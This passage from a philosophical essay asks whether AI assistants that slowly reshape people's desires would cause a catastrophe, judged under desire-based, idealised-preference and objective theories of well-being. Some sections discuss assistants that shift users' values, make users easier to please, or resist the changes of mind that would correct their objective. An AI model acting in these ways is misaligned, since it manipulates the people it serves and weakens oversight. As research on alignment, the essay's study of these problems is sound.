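A reactive theory can count the change as a loss, however many new desires it brings, only if it leaves those desires out of the sum. But it cannot ignore them completely. Once Mira longs for a new story every evening, giving her one does her good. A neighbour who sees the change coming, and cannot stop it, also does her good by collecting stories for her in advance. A satisfactory theory would fit both judgements and still imply that acquiring the desires did not benefit Mira.

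In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues for antifrustrationism, the view that having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. Peter Singer has compared the idea to a ledger, in which a new desire is a debt and satisfying it only clears the debt. Kate is therefore no better off for wanting a red tree and having one, whereas giving Mira her story does help her, because she already wants it. Fehige accepts the bleak implication that people who got everything they ever wanted would be no better off than if they had never been born, and that one frustrated desire would make them worse off. Singer suggested allowing a certain amount of frustration before a life counts as bad, but conceded that any such baseline looks ad hoc.

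Antifrustrationism condemns what happened to Mira only if her lost desires still count. Judged by the desires she holds at each time, she goes from −4 to 0. Hemmerich makes a similar objection with the case of Beth, a prisoner who badly wants to be free. She can try to escape through a tunnel, which will probably work, or take a pill that is certain to remove her wish for freedom. If frustration is all that matters, she should take the pill. If lost desires do count, Mira drops from −4 to −9, and no number of satisfied new desires can make up for it. Antifrustrationism also makes Greaves's test for catastrophe unusable, because the test measures other losses against the loss from extinction. On this view, even the best possible future would be worth no more than zero, so extinction would not deprive humanity of anything good.

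Another option is to exclude desires with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis or subliminal advertising. If the assistants' influence is of that kind, Mira's eight new desires drop out and she scores 0, which is less than +2. But then none of her remaining desires counts, so taking away her stories would do her no harm, which is hard to believe. If the influence was innocent, all eight count in full. The assistants deceived nobody, so it is far from obvious that their influence belongs in the same category as hypnosis. Even with this restriction, the proactive view still implies that creating and satisfying more desires with acceptable causes is a benefit.

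On actualism, how good any possible life is for someone depends on the desires she actually has. If Mira never changes, her actual desires are the old ten, by which her changed life would have scored −8 and her unchanged life scores +2. If she does change, she actually has the new eight. Suppose that without the change she would have got only two of those eight things, because she would not have looked for the rest. By her new desires alone, her changed life scores +8 and her unchanged life −4. If the old desires count too, the scores are 0 and −2. So the change is good for her if it happens and would have been bad for her if it doesn't, which gives no stable answer to someone deciding whether to prevent it. Actualism also implies that, if she changes, she would have been badly off in her old life because she would have missed entertainments she would never have wanted in that life.

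A theory might instead count only a person's present desires. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change ...*, points to an account that Henry Sidgwick discussed, on which people's future good is what they would now want if they foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of each choice open to them. If Mira would still want her old life after fully imagining both lives, the change is a loss for her. Once she has changed, the verdict reverses because her present desires are the new ones, so whether the same life has gone well depends on when it is judged.

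Counting only present desires also conflicts with ordinary prudence. A young man who doesn't care about his old age still has reason to save for it. And what people want most now can be bad for them. In a case from Heathwood's 2019 paper, you divert a runaway trolley onto yourself to save five people. You do what you most want to do, but dying is not best for you.

The most careful proposal makes well-being relative to the person judging it. An agent judging at a given moment counts a desire only if its existence does not depend on what the agent does at that moment. A developer deciding whether to release an assistant that will change Mira must therefore ignore the desires it would create. The developer counts only her old desires and sees a loss, with −8 against +2. The neighbour has no say in the change, so must count the new desires, and collecting stories for her is a benefit. Once Mira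 has changed, the developer must count the new desires too, and has a reason to supply the stories.

This proposal gets both of the awkward judgements right, but it has considerable drawbacks. The neighbour has to regard the change itself as good for Mira if it gives her more than ten satisfied new desires. So does Mira, if she has no control over it. The developer would then have to regard the change as a harm, while Mira could correctly regard it as a benefit. The proposal also works poorly for a change that nobody planned. Each engineer, manager and user in the contented population's history influenced only a small part of what happened. Nearly all of the new desires would have existed whatever any one of them did, so those desires count. The proposal gives grounds for condemning a tyrant who redesigns a whole population, but much weaker grounds for objecting to the gradual drift that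 Wei Dai described.

### Reasons to refuse a change that does no harm

The philosopher Dale Dorsey applies the reactive idea to prudence, which concerns what people have reason to do for their own sake, rather than to well-being. In Dorsey's example, Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests, which she would pass, or take a pill that makes her prefer to stay a pilot for good. Dorsey accepts that she would be just as well off either way, since each life would give her what she then wanted, but thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. On this view, a fact cannot count in favour of an action if it becomes a reason only because of that action, and Faith would want to stay a pilot only because she took the pill.

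On Dorsey's account, Mira's eight new desires give her no reason to accept the change, and her old ones give her a reason to refuse it, so she should refuse even if the change would increase her total well-being. But a catastrophe is a loss of value, and the account does not imply that the changed world contains less value. It could show at most that people would be foolish to choose that world, and nobody in the contented population ever faced that choice as a whole.

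Heathwood thinks it paradoxical that prudence could forbid people to do what is best for them, and argues that our reaction to Faith's case is misleading. Suppose there is no pill, but if Faith thinks about the decision a little longer, she will find being a pilot more attractive and choose that. As with the pill, her preference changes only because of what she does. Dorsey's principle implies that she has more reason to become an astronaut now than to go on thinking, which seems wrong.

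Heathwood suspects that three features of the original case distort people's judgement. People dislike mind-altering pills, Faith has had her ambition for a long time, and being an astronaut seems a greater achievement. A further case removes all three. Riesen, who has never had a view about house colours before, has to paint his new house white or grey. He now prefers white, but if he thinks for longer he will come to prefer grey, and he will be happy with whichever colour he picks. Dorsey's principle implies that he should choose white at once, but it hardly seems to matter what he does.

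The case of the contented population involves no pill either, but it does have the other two features. These people had valued friendship, inquiry and self-government for years, and these seem more worthwhile than easy entertainment. If their fate seems bad because what they gave up was more worthwhile, the judgement depends on an objective account of value. If it seems bad because they had valued those things for years, the judgement depends on whether desires still count after people lose them. Heathwood is right that Dorsey's principle was supposed to work without either assumption. But we can learn little from Riesen's case about people who give up nearly everything they care about, because he has almost nothing at stake.

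Heathwood's last case shows that desires created by a choice sometimes have to count. Steven is severely depressed and lives in cold Fargo, North Dakota, where he will stay. Two drugs would cure him equally well, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. At present he doesn't care about the weather, or even about whether he will like it later. He should obviously take the drug that makes him like the cold. But his preference for cold weather would exist only because he took that drug, so under Dorsey's principle it cannot count in the drug's favour.

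A defender of the reactive view could answer that the other drug is worse because it creates a desire that the weather will frustrate. Creating a frustrated desire would be a harm, while creating a satisfied one would be neutral. This answer explains Steven's case without counting Mira's new desires as a benefit, but the defender needs to justify treating satisfaction and frustration differently.

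### Preference-affecting views

St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, defends preference-affecting views, a family of theories that would extend this neutrality to ethics as a whole. On these views, satisfying preferences is good, but creating new satisfied preferences is not good for its own sake. St. Jules cites Barry and the philosopher Krister Bykvist as earlier sources for the idea.

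St. Jules adapts a case from Richard Arneson, in which a happily married philosopher with a loving family and a passion for mountain biking could take a pill that would make them leave all this behind, live modestly and read about science all day, and be even more satisfied. St. Jules argues that if the philosopher prefers not to take the pill, it would be worse for them to take it, however large the gain. This follows what St. Jules calls the Platinum Rule, which is to treat people as they would have us treat them. Forcing the pill on the philosopher breaks the rule at that moment, even if they approve afterwards, while not forcing it neglects nobody, because the later desires never exist.

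An obvious objection is that people often undervalue their own future interests, as the young man does when he refuses to save. St. Jules replies that the young man is neglecting desires he will have, because he will grow old whatever he decides, whereas the philosopher who refuses the pill ignores only desires that will never exist. This shows that refusing the pill wrongs nobody, but someone on the proactive side would say that the philosopher has still missed a better life.

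Arneson concluded instead that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. One could take the same attitude to Mira, arguing that her two sets of desires are too different to compare. But St. Jules points out that her fate would then give us no reason to prevent the change. The contented population would therefore be neither a catastrophe nor a success.

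Preference-affecting views come in several forms, which correspond to theories in population ethics about whose lives matter. A presentist view counts only preferences that exist now. A necessitarian view counts only those that will exist whatever we choose. St. Jules rejects both and favours giving some weight to preferences whose existence depends on our choices, without treating the creation of satisfied ones as a benefit. St. Jules leans towards an actualist version because of the case of the philosopher, but that version would have to deal with actualism's unstable verdict on Mira.

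A hybrid view would give new satisfied preferences some weight, but less than old ones. By her old desires alone, Mira loses 10 points, from +2 to −8. If each new satisfied desire counts for half a point, she needs more than 20 of them for the change to be a gain. St. Jules thinks that even this view imposes too much on people. The hybrid does allow for welcome surprises, such as the man who dreaded fatherhood and came to love it, but nothing about Mira's desires determines whether the right weight is a half or a tenth.

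In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing a similar decision should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Mira's change is 10 points worse than staying as she is by her old desires and 12 points better by her new ones, assuming, as before, that she would otherwise have got two of the eight new things. The average therefore favours refusing the change if her old desires get more than about 55 per cent of the weight. A person deciding in advance may well give their old desires that much weight, but the contented population would give theirs less each year and might end up approving of every further step.

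Mira's change is most clearly bad on preference-affecting views, which can easily imply that the first generation suffers a serious loss. They less easily imply a catastrophe in which humanity loses most of what its future could have been worth, because most of that worth would normally come from people who do not yet exist. St. Jules expects these views to give less priority to preventing extinction, because on them there is no positive value in creating future people who get what they want. Children who grow up in the contented population have lost nothing they wanted, and on the proactive view they may be better off than their grandparents were.

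### Desires about the future

On the preference-satisfaction account, the change may count as bad even if we include everyone's new desires. Many people already want to go on caring about their friends, or want the world to remain curious and free after they die. If the change frustrates these desires, it is bad for the people who have them, whatever else it brings.

R. M. Hare's version of the theory excludes this kind of harm. As Heathwood explains, Hare counted only desires about what happens at the time one has them. On this rule, Mira's present wish to value friendship in thirty years does not count now because it is about the future, and will not count then because she will no longer have it. Similarly, a man who wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but dreads it when the day comes, would gain nothing by forcing himself to jump to satisfy his old desire.

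But the skydiver wanted to jump on the assumption that he would still want to when the time came. Philosophers call such a desire conditional on its own persistence. Someone who wants to go on caring about the truth makes no such assumption, since losing that concern is what they want to avoid. Heathwood discusses theories that ignore past desires only when those desires are conditional in this way. On such a theory, the skydiver loses nothing by staying on the ground, but Mira's wish to remain a friend to her friends still counts against the change.

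Mira's earlier wish would still have to be very strong, or have some special authority, to outweigh decades of satisfied desires for entertainment. In Parfit's example, the addict's wish not to be addicted was real, but the daily satisfactions outweighed it. Mira's wish doesn't gain special authority just because it concerns her life as a whole, since after the change she also has a view about her life as a whole, and she is glad to be as she is. The theory would need a reason other than timing to put the earlier view first. If coming earlier were enough, people could never benefit from growing out of a youthful plan.

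Desires about the world after one's death avoid this difficulty, because a dead person has no later self who might approve. Suppose Mira's grandfather, who died before the change, wanted his descendants to govern themselves. On the unrestricted theory, the end of elections frustrates his desire and makes his life go worse, even though he never knew of it. Many people find this hard to accept. Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger, hoping they recover, and never hearing of them again. It seems odd to claim that his life goes better if the stranger recovers.

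Heathwood describes two restrictions that would avoid this result by excluding the grandfather's desire. Mark Overvold counted only desires for things that can happen at a given time only if the person exists then. A desire about one's descendants fails this test, but so does a fan's desire for their team to win, and a win does seem good for the fan. The other restriction counts only what enters or affects a person's experience. It excludes the grandfather's desire because he experienced nothing of the change, but it also implies that a partner's secret betrayal doesn't harm someone who never finds out if it affects nothing else in their life. Dorsey has suggested that satisfying a past desire can benefit a person retroactively, at the time they had it. That would explain how the dead can be harmed, although it means that events today can alter how well someone's life was going fifty years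 ago.

Even if all these desires count, they may matter little on the proactive view. Suppose that 10 billion people are alive when the change begins and that a trillion are born later, all into the contented world. Measured by their old desires alone, the first group lose 10 points each, as Mira does, or 100 billion in total. The later people would have scored +2 each in the old world and score +8 in the new one, so they gain 6 trillion points in total, 60 times the loss. The first group's wishes about the distant future could reverse this result only if they were enormously strong or had priority over the satisfaction of everyone born later.

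On a strict reactive view, the gain to later people doesn't count, because creating their satisfied desires benefits nobody. What matters most about the far future may then be whether it fulfills what people alive now want for it. If they care a great deal that their descendants love, learn and govern themselves, the contented population could frustrate most of what anyone had wanted from humanity's future. If few of them care, the same future would be no catastrophe on this view. The order of events therefore matters. An assistant that made people indifferent to their descendants before it changed how those descendants lived would leave fewer desires for the second change to frustrate.

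## If value lies in what people would want under ideal conditions

People can want something that is bad for them by their own standards. A man who mistakes a glass of bleach for water wants to drink it, though it will hurt him. On the idealised-preference account, his good depends on what he would want if he knew the facts and thought clearly, so drinking the bleach does him no good. We might use the same test to decide between Mira's old desires and her new ones. If the contented population would want their old lives back once fully informed, they are mistaken, by their own standards, about what is good for them.

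Whether they would want them back depends on how we construct the ideal person, and above all on whether we start with Mira before or after the change.

### Building an ideal self

In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, that works on people as they are. A person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at the moments when they matter, without praise, blame or pressure from anyone they look up to. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives this process, however the person acquired it.

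In 1982, the economist John Harsanyi appealed to the preferences someone would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. But a fully informed person has different needs from an ignorant one. crazy88, the pseudonymous co-author of a forum post on these theories, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She has good reason to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and wouldn't bother. Peter Railton's 1986 definition avoids this problem by making the ideal self an adviser. On his definition, a person's good is what their fully and vividly informed self would want them to want, given the situation they are actually in.

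In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a future superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, could think more quickly, had become the kind of people they hope to be, and had spent longer growing up together. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. The AI predicts that Fred would choose box B if he knew this, and concludes that he wants box B in the sense that matters.

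| Proposal | Who reflects | What improves | Whose verdict counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | The actual person | Vivid awareness of the available facts | The person afterwards |
| Harsanyi | An ideal version of the person | Knowledge, care and state of mind | The ideal version, on what it wants |
| Railton | An ideal version of the person | Knowledge and reasoning | The ideal version, on what the actual person should want |
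| Yudkowsky | Humanity, as an AI models it | Knowledge, speed of thought, character and shared experience | Wishes on which the improved people strongly agree |

Fred's boxes are an easy case because he lacks only one fact that his ideal self would have. Yudkowsky names three problems that can arise in harder predictions: "spread", when someone's reflection could go in many directions; "muddle", when their wishes contradict each other; and "distance", when the result would be hard to explain to them as they are now. The more of these problems there are, the less the AI should push for anything specific, although it should still listen for warnings. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote ideal selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake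 that already exists. Yudkowsky was still revising the plan as he wrote it, and by the end he treated such rules as optional.

Coherent extrapolated volition is a plan for building an AI, while the philosophers were trying to define what is good for a person. As crazy88 observes, a definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, but a method for finding out what people value can be useful even if it is only roughly right. We need the definition to say whether the contented population has suffered a catastrophe, so the objections to ideal selves apply fully here.

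### Starting from the changed person

Suppose we idealise Mira after the change. She already has most of the information, because the assistants answer her questions truthfully. More careful reasoning would remove any contradictions in what she wants, but wanting only easy entertainment is not a contradiction. She also need not have misjudged the means to her ends, as Fred did, since her stories do give her what she wants. Her new desires may therefore survive idealisation, unless some fact would make her care about friendship again.

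Many people who hold this account doubt that facts alone could do that. They are drawn to the account because they agree with David Hume that people can learn from facts how to get what they want, but never what to want for its own sake. If Mira cannot learn what to care about from limited knowledge, it is unclear why she could learn it from complete knowledge.

One could idealise only Mira as she was before the change. That version of her would probably condemn what happened, but we would get this verdict only by considering her earlier self alone. It would be as unstable as the verdict of any theory that counts only present desires. A theory that is neutral about time would count the idealised preferences of both selves, and the later self may well approve of the change. Idealising corrects each self's errors without settling their disagreement.

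Vivid experience might change Mira's preferences more than plain facts would. She remembers evenings with her friends, but she may remember them as duller than they were. A few more evenings with them might revive her taste for company and make the stories seem thin. If so, she is mistaken by her own standards even if she refuses to try, because the test depends on what she would want after the exposure, not on whether she would agree to it. Brandt's version would then count against her new life.

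But complete information also includes what it is like to spend years with stories made perfectly for one's own mind. If Mira had known at the start how that pleasure feels, she might have abandoned her friends then. She could describe this as learning how good such a life is, while her friends could call it an addiction that she has come to endorse. Both descriptions fit the facts about her experience, and we cannot say which is right without already having a view about what she should value.

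Yudkowsky also takes into account people's wishes about their own character, which looks more promising. In one example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred's hatred shrank as he wishes, he would be horrified at the plan, so his extrapolated volition does not include the killing. This works because Fred has a meta-preference against his own motive. Mira had a meta-preference of this kind before the change, when she wished to remain a friend to her friends. Afterwards she is glad to be as she is, so she may have no meta-preference left that the procedure could use.

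The date when an AI begins to extrapolate therefore matters a great deal. Yudkowsky wanted to start from the people alive when the first such AI was built, and thought some key decisions about the future rightly belonged to them. A procedure that started before the assistants had changed anyone could rule out the drift, because it is meant to check in advance for things people would predictably regret, but one that started thirty years later could approve the result.

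### If reflection would lead to the same place

Perhaps the starting point matters less than this suggests. Mira might reach the same conclusions whether she started reflecting before or after the change, if she reflected well enough and for long enough.

Agreement between ideal selves does not automatically favour the older values, because those selves could agree that easy entertainment is the best life. There would then be no catastrophe on this account, and the people who would have refused the change were wrong, like the man who dreaded fatherhood.

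Suppose instead that both would settle on friendship, inquiry and self-government. Everyone in the contented population is then mistaken by the standards they would reach themselves. If they are still reflecting, they will eventually correct the mistake, and the change is a temporary setback. People's lives in the meantime are worse than they could have been, but that period is a small part of a long future.

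If people have stopped reflecting, the loss may be permanent, because the fact that everyone would accept an ideal standard doesn't make anyone consult it. If a society has a 1 per cent chance each year of seriously reconsidering how it lives, the average wait is about a century. If the yearly chance is one in ten million, the average wait is ten million years, and a society with only a million years ahead of it has about a 90 per cent chance of never reconsidering.

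The contented population looks more like the second society. They gave up inquiry, among other things, and they have no elections or long arguments with friends that might reopen the question. On the idealised-preference account, this is the clearest case for calling the change a catastrophe, because the verdict does not depend on ranking the earlier generation's values above the later one's. But it does depend on reflection from the two starting points converging.

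Wei Dai describes the issue in terms of a "basin of attraction", like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the same lowest point wherever it is released. If human values have a broad basin of this kind, people who start out somewhat wrong about what matters will still come to the right view. If the basin is narrow, small early errors could grow.

Dai was responding to Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, who argued that an AI that accepts correction from its overseer should make fewer errors about the overseer's preferences over time. Even an imperfect understanding of those preferences would include the overseer's wish for the AI to understand them better. Dai replied that the overseer may be mistaken too. They may give too much weight to the ideology of the day, or rush into new kinds of experience. Worse, they may not want to hear arguments against their moral beliefs, or may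 prefer advisers who agree with them. An AI that keeps getting better at serving this person will preserve those faults, unless the person and the AI together tend towards better values.

One reply was that the basin may be broad in some directions and narrow in others. People who hold a false moral belief but care about finding their mistakes may recover from quite a large error. Losing that concern is more dangerous, even if their other values stay the same, because people need it to correct their errors. If this is right, the contented population could be in trouble even if human values are robust in most other ways. But nobody has established the basin's shape, and Dai asked how anyone could find out whether it is broad.

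### How much could bad reflection cost?

Christiano has suggested separating deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes thinking about what we want, learning from each other and resolving disagreements. People now have to do this while making money, campaigning for office and preparing for war, and these pressures push them towards beliefs that succeed in competition and away from ones they would endorse. If AI systems could compete on their behalf and keep them safe, people could take their time deliberating. Christiano imagined communities that go on living recognisable lives and change themselves gradually, with each generation raising the next.

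The contented population was shielded from competition in much the same way, and it stopped deliberating. Christiano saw this danger. A community that reasons very poorly would normally lose ground to others that understand the world better. If its AI systems protect its share of resources whatever it believes, nothing outside the community will force it to notice its mistakes. Christiano still favoured separating deliberation from competition overall, perhaps with some safe forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live.

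Dai was less hopeful. He suspected that human deliberation has progressed largely because of competition. In his account, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment, and other societies adopted them under conquest, to avoid conquest, or to become as rich as Europe. People also argue partly to show that they are clever or loyal, since this wins them allies and status. Beliefs that serve this purpose can drift like fashions in clothes. If AI took over the competition, the drift might continue unchecked, and people might lose much of their motive for arguing about values.

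Dai expected humanity to lose well over half of the future's potential value to bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that it would lose 10 per cent to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent to harder ones. He thought the easy failures would do most of their damage by letting people lock in a poor view too early. Both estimates are intuitions, and they average over many possible futures. An expected loss of 20 per cent could come from a one-in-five chance of losing everything, so even Christiano's lower estimate is compatible with a catastrophe.

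The evidence is thin on both sides. Christiano saw little sign in history of the permanent backsliding that Dai feared. Dai could not offer an example, since nobody can observe the far future, and relied on what he saw as a steep recent decline in public reasoning. That decline may reverse, as earlier ones have, but earlier societies recovered under outside pressures that capable AI might remove, so their recoveries are limited evidence that future societies would recover too. Christiano, though the more optimistic of the two, rated the problem as about as important as AI alignment and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

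### If reflection would lead apart

The two Miras might never agree, however well they reflected, because the order in which people meet ideas can affect which views they end up with. In ordinary life, for example, a chance friendship may lead someone to different politics. Yudkowsky allowed that different initial definitions of what people would want might lead to different stable endpoints. When humanity's reflection could go several ways, he wanted the AI to keep the options open and wait for people to decide. If their wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted it to shut down safely.

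If the old Mira and the new Mira would want different things under ideal conditions, the idealized old Mira would call the change a catastrophe and the idealized new Mira would not. Both have all the facts, and neither has made an error that the other could point out, so someone neutral would have to decide between them.

The obvious candidate is a judge who knows what it is like to live both lives. In 1994 objections summarised by crazy88, the philosopher David Sobel argued that such a judge may be impossible. Some lives can be assessed only by living them, and living one may change how a person experiences another. After years of effortless pleasure, Mira could no longer experience a difficult friendship the way someone who had never known anything easier would. Sobel thought the best remedy would be for the judge to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories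 at the end.

But remembering a life is different from living it. A judge who suddenly recalls both lives will do so with a particular point of view and particular tastes, and may no longer be able to appreciate what one of the lives was like. Sobel added that the process might drive the judge insane. We can require that the ideal self be sane, but perhaps nobody could go through the process, stay sane, and still resemble Mira closely enough to speak for her.

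Connie Rosati, who gave ideal-adviser theories their name in 1995, raised a related difficulty about identity. To appreciate every life open to her, Mira would need capacities and feelings she lacks. Acquiring them could turn her into someone else, whose advice might have no special authority over her. Rosati also argued that a person's good must suit the person. Someone who comes to care about new things through hypnosis or indoctrination has been altered to fit them, which is different from finding that they suit her. This supports the old Mira's complaint. But if the complaint rests on how Mira changed, it no longer depends on what she would want after ideal reflection.

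Defenders can say that the adviser need not be the same person as Mira, as long as she develops from Mira through steps that Mira has reason to trust. This is plausible for a short series of steps. But a being with literally complete information would need a mind far larger than any human's, and its favourite world might contain nothing that Mira recognised as worthwhile. It could truthfully tell Mira that she would agree if she became like it, but the contented Mira could truthfully tell the old Mira the same thing.

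Another reply replaces the single judge with a parliament, a model that crazy88 takes from Nick Bostrom. Its members are simulated versions of a person that have developed from different starting times and along different paths, and they vote and bargain over what to do. No member has to live every life, so amnesia is unnecessary, and the vote settles disagreements between earlier and later selves.

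The parliament settles them only after someone has allocated its seats. Suppose Mira lives 35 years before the change and 50 years after it. If the parliament draws its members evenly from every year of her life, the contented versions hold about 59 per cent of the seats, but if it draws only from the years before the change, they hold none. crazy88 similarly worries that, because some possible lives would drive a person mad, a random selection might produce a parliament of the insane. No member has lived every kind of life, so members may still misjudge the lives they do not know. The problem also arises on a larger scale among many people. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks whether ideal advisers in a community could still rank the same options differently, and treats such disagreement as a problem of combining preferences.

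Sobel's remaining objection concerns the old Mira's ideal self. An ideal adviser who has known perfection might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. This judgement could reflect the size of the loss more than the quality of the life. People tend to feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so a loss of 10 points might feel like one of 20 to 25. This tendency may also explain part of the horror people feel at the contented population. A good procedure would correct for the exaggeration, but a new life that is 10 points worse by the old standard would still be 10 points worse after the correction.

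### Who chooses the procedure?

A critic of the contented population might say that some ways of reflecting are better than others, and that this population's way is bad. To accept this, we would need a reason to prefer one way of reflecting over another, and that reason could not depend on the values in dispute.

The facts do not seem to settle which conditions are ideal. Most people would trust their judgment more when calm than when angry, and would want their ideal self to have a vivid imagination and empathy. But these are choices about what to admire in a thinker, and a passionate person might reasonably ask why calm judgments should be decisive. In science we can prefer methods that have produced true results. We cannot choose ideal conditions that way, because on this account the result of ideal reflection is what makes something valuable, so there is no independent truth about value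 to check it against.

If we use the procedure for reflection that a person already endorses, the old Mira would choose long arguments with people who disagree with her, while the new one might choose a pleasant afternoon's thought. This approach also treats people as infallible about how to reflect, even if they would choose a method that closes their minds early. Appealing to the procedure they would endorse after ideal reflection is circular, like telling a divided committee to use the best voting rule to choose its voting rule. It also doesn't help much if people endorse a procedure after going through it, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably believe the brainwashing had made them see clearly.

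A defender can accept some of this vagueness. Heaps exist even though no exact number of grains makes one, and a theory of a person's good may be just as imprecise about borderline cases. Ideal versions of Mira might disagree about how much solitude is best and still agree that she should not spend her life eating bricks. Such partial agreement could be enough to count some futures as disasters. It helps less with the contented population, because the disagreement there is about the value of nearly everything they do.

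Carroll and colleagues offer a rule that avoids choosing a judge. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every point of view the person could come to hold rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop), for every θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π as someone in cognitive state θ would judge it, and π_noop is the policy of inaction. The assistants' effect on Mira fails this test because her old self rates the changed life below the life she would have had without them. But the rule is very cautious. In Bob's case only inaction passes, and a single fanatical point of view can rule out almost any improvement. Once the change has happened, the rule is also unlikely to support reversing it, because the contented people would object.

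If no neutral judge exists, people who oppose the change must rely on their own values. They need not give those values up just because other people, or their own altered selves, would have different ones. Someone who learned that their ideal self would be cruel could reject that self and the process that led to it. Similarly, people alive now can decide that a future without friendship or inquiry would be a catastrophe by the standard they choose to uphold. But they would have to accept that the contented population could reject that standard without being mistaken.

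For decisions about the future, it may not matter much whether everyone would agree on reflection. If people would value friendship and inquiry on reflection, permanently losing them is a terrible loss by that standard, whether or not their changed descendants would also see it that way. Preserving people's ability to reflect guards against this loss if everyone would agree, and slowing the change gives people longer to decide if they would not. But freezing present values would be a mistake in either case, since those values may contain errors as serious as the acceptance of slavery. Yudkowsky left room for moral growth in his proposal for this reason.

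### Serving an ideal standard

Suppose that developers somehow identify the right ideal standard. They might try to train an assistant to maximise it directly. In the model of changing users that Carroll and colleagues developed, this is the "privileged reward" objective:

Σ Rθ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The standard θ* represents one privileged point of view and is used to score every step, whatever the user thinks at the time. Carroll and colleagues give two examples: coherent extrapolated volition and attempts to remove known biases from people's preferences. If developers choose θ* well, the assistant cannot raise its score by making the user easier to please, because the user's new ratings do not affect the score.

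The assistant may still change what the user wants. If Derek's ambition to be a poet is the privileged standard, the assistant again pushes him into a life he comes to hate. It meets that standard even though it has led Derek to stop wanting to be a poet.

The same could happen to an entire society with an admirable standard. Suppose θ* gives 10 points for each year in which science advances quickly and 6 for each year in which it advances slowly. The AI can do all the research itself, in which case people will lose interest in science, or it can teach people and work at their pace. The first option scores higher, so the AI chooses it. The people whose reflection produced θ* may have loved inquiry, but the score depends only on the state of the world, the AI's action and what happens next. Unless the developers include people's states of mind in their description of the world, the loss of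 curiosity doesn't lower the score.

Developers could add 5 points for each year in which people remain curious. Teaching would then have the highest score, at 11. But the assistant would also have a reason to keep people as the standard requires. If the standard omits something or gives it the wrong value, the assistant may resist the very changes of mind that would reveal the error. Developers can reduce this risk by letting people revise the standard, but that brings back the danger that the assistant will influence the revision.

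### When AI helps people reflect

An AI assistant could greatly help someone work out what they value. It can find counterarguments, describe unfamiliar ways of life and point out contradictions in the person's views. It would also choose which argument the person hears first and when to stop. If the order of arguments affects where reflection leads, these choices could determine what the person ends up valuing.

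Brandt's requirement that nobody use prestige or praise would be hard to meet with an assistant that users already admire and that developers have trained on users' approval. Even careful instructions may not prevent an assistant from influencing users. Rahman and colleagues tested assistants that were instructed not to recommend a decision, but they still briefly shifted people's priorities. Someone who reflected with an assistant every day might have little time to recover from such shifts.

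One test for whether reflection has been corrupted is whether the same process would have convinced the person of anything. The chatbot in the Hong Kong study could move moral ratings either way, so its changing someone's mind is poor evidence that the new view is better. The test misses influences that work because of their content. A novel might turn most of its readers into egoists without false statements or errors in logic, and no other message would have the same effect. The test also counts some harmless influences as corrupting. People become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few would call that attachment a corruption.

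Some researchers would protect reflection by having an AI learn from people in safe and familiar surroundings, or from a model of such people. But sheltered people may lack knowledge that comes only from experience. The journalist Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable method of interrogation, but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it. Christiano answers that people in an ideal process could choose to have such experiences once they were ready. This is reasonable for an experience that informs people without changing them much. It gives less protection against a pleasure that would change how they judged everything afterwards, because they would have to decide whether they were ready before they knew what it would do to them.

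Other people's AI assistants are another problem. Christiano concedes that persuasion fits neatly into neither deliberation nor competition. People need to hear good arguments from those who believe them, but if Alice and Bob each have a powerful AI, each also has a motive to mislead the other and to become smarter faster than is wise. They could reflect separately for a long time, but then they would not learn from each other, and one of them might come back hostile. They could agree not to manipulate each other, but they would first have to define manipulation. Christiano expects the result to be messy.

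Dai thinks a solution may require a breakthrough in understanding how to reflect on values, one so convincing that everyone comes to agree with it. He also points out that people use moral views to compete for status and seldom admit it, which may distort reflection even if the philosophical problem is solved. Universal agreement would be reassuring only if people had reached it independently, because a sufficiently persuasive AI could also produce it. Agreement would be better evidence if it emerged both among groups that had reflected with different assistants and among groups that had used none. Groups using rival companies' assistants might still not be independent enough, since rival models can share a slant, as they did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

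## If value does not depend on what people want

If friendship and knowledge are good for Mira whatever she wants, the change could be a terrible loss even if no version of her, however well informed, would ever regret it. An objective account therefore provides a standard that stays the same while people's preferences change, which the idealised-preference account could not. But it implies that a change was bad only if people end up with less of what is really good, so a change they would have done anything to avoid could still be an improvement.

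### Lists, capacities and pleasure

An objective-list theory names several goods, each of which makes a person's life better in itself. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, defends a list of six: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy, and health. Reichlin accepts that someone may flourish with little or none of one of these goods, and that people may reasonably give them different priorities.

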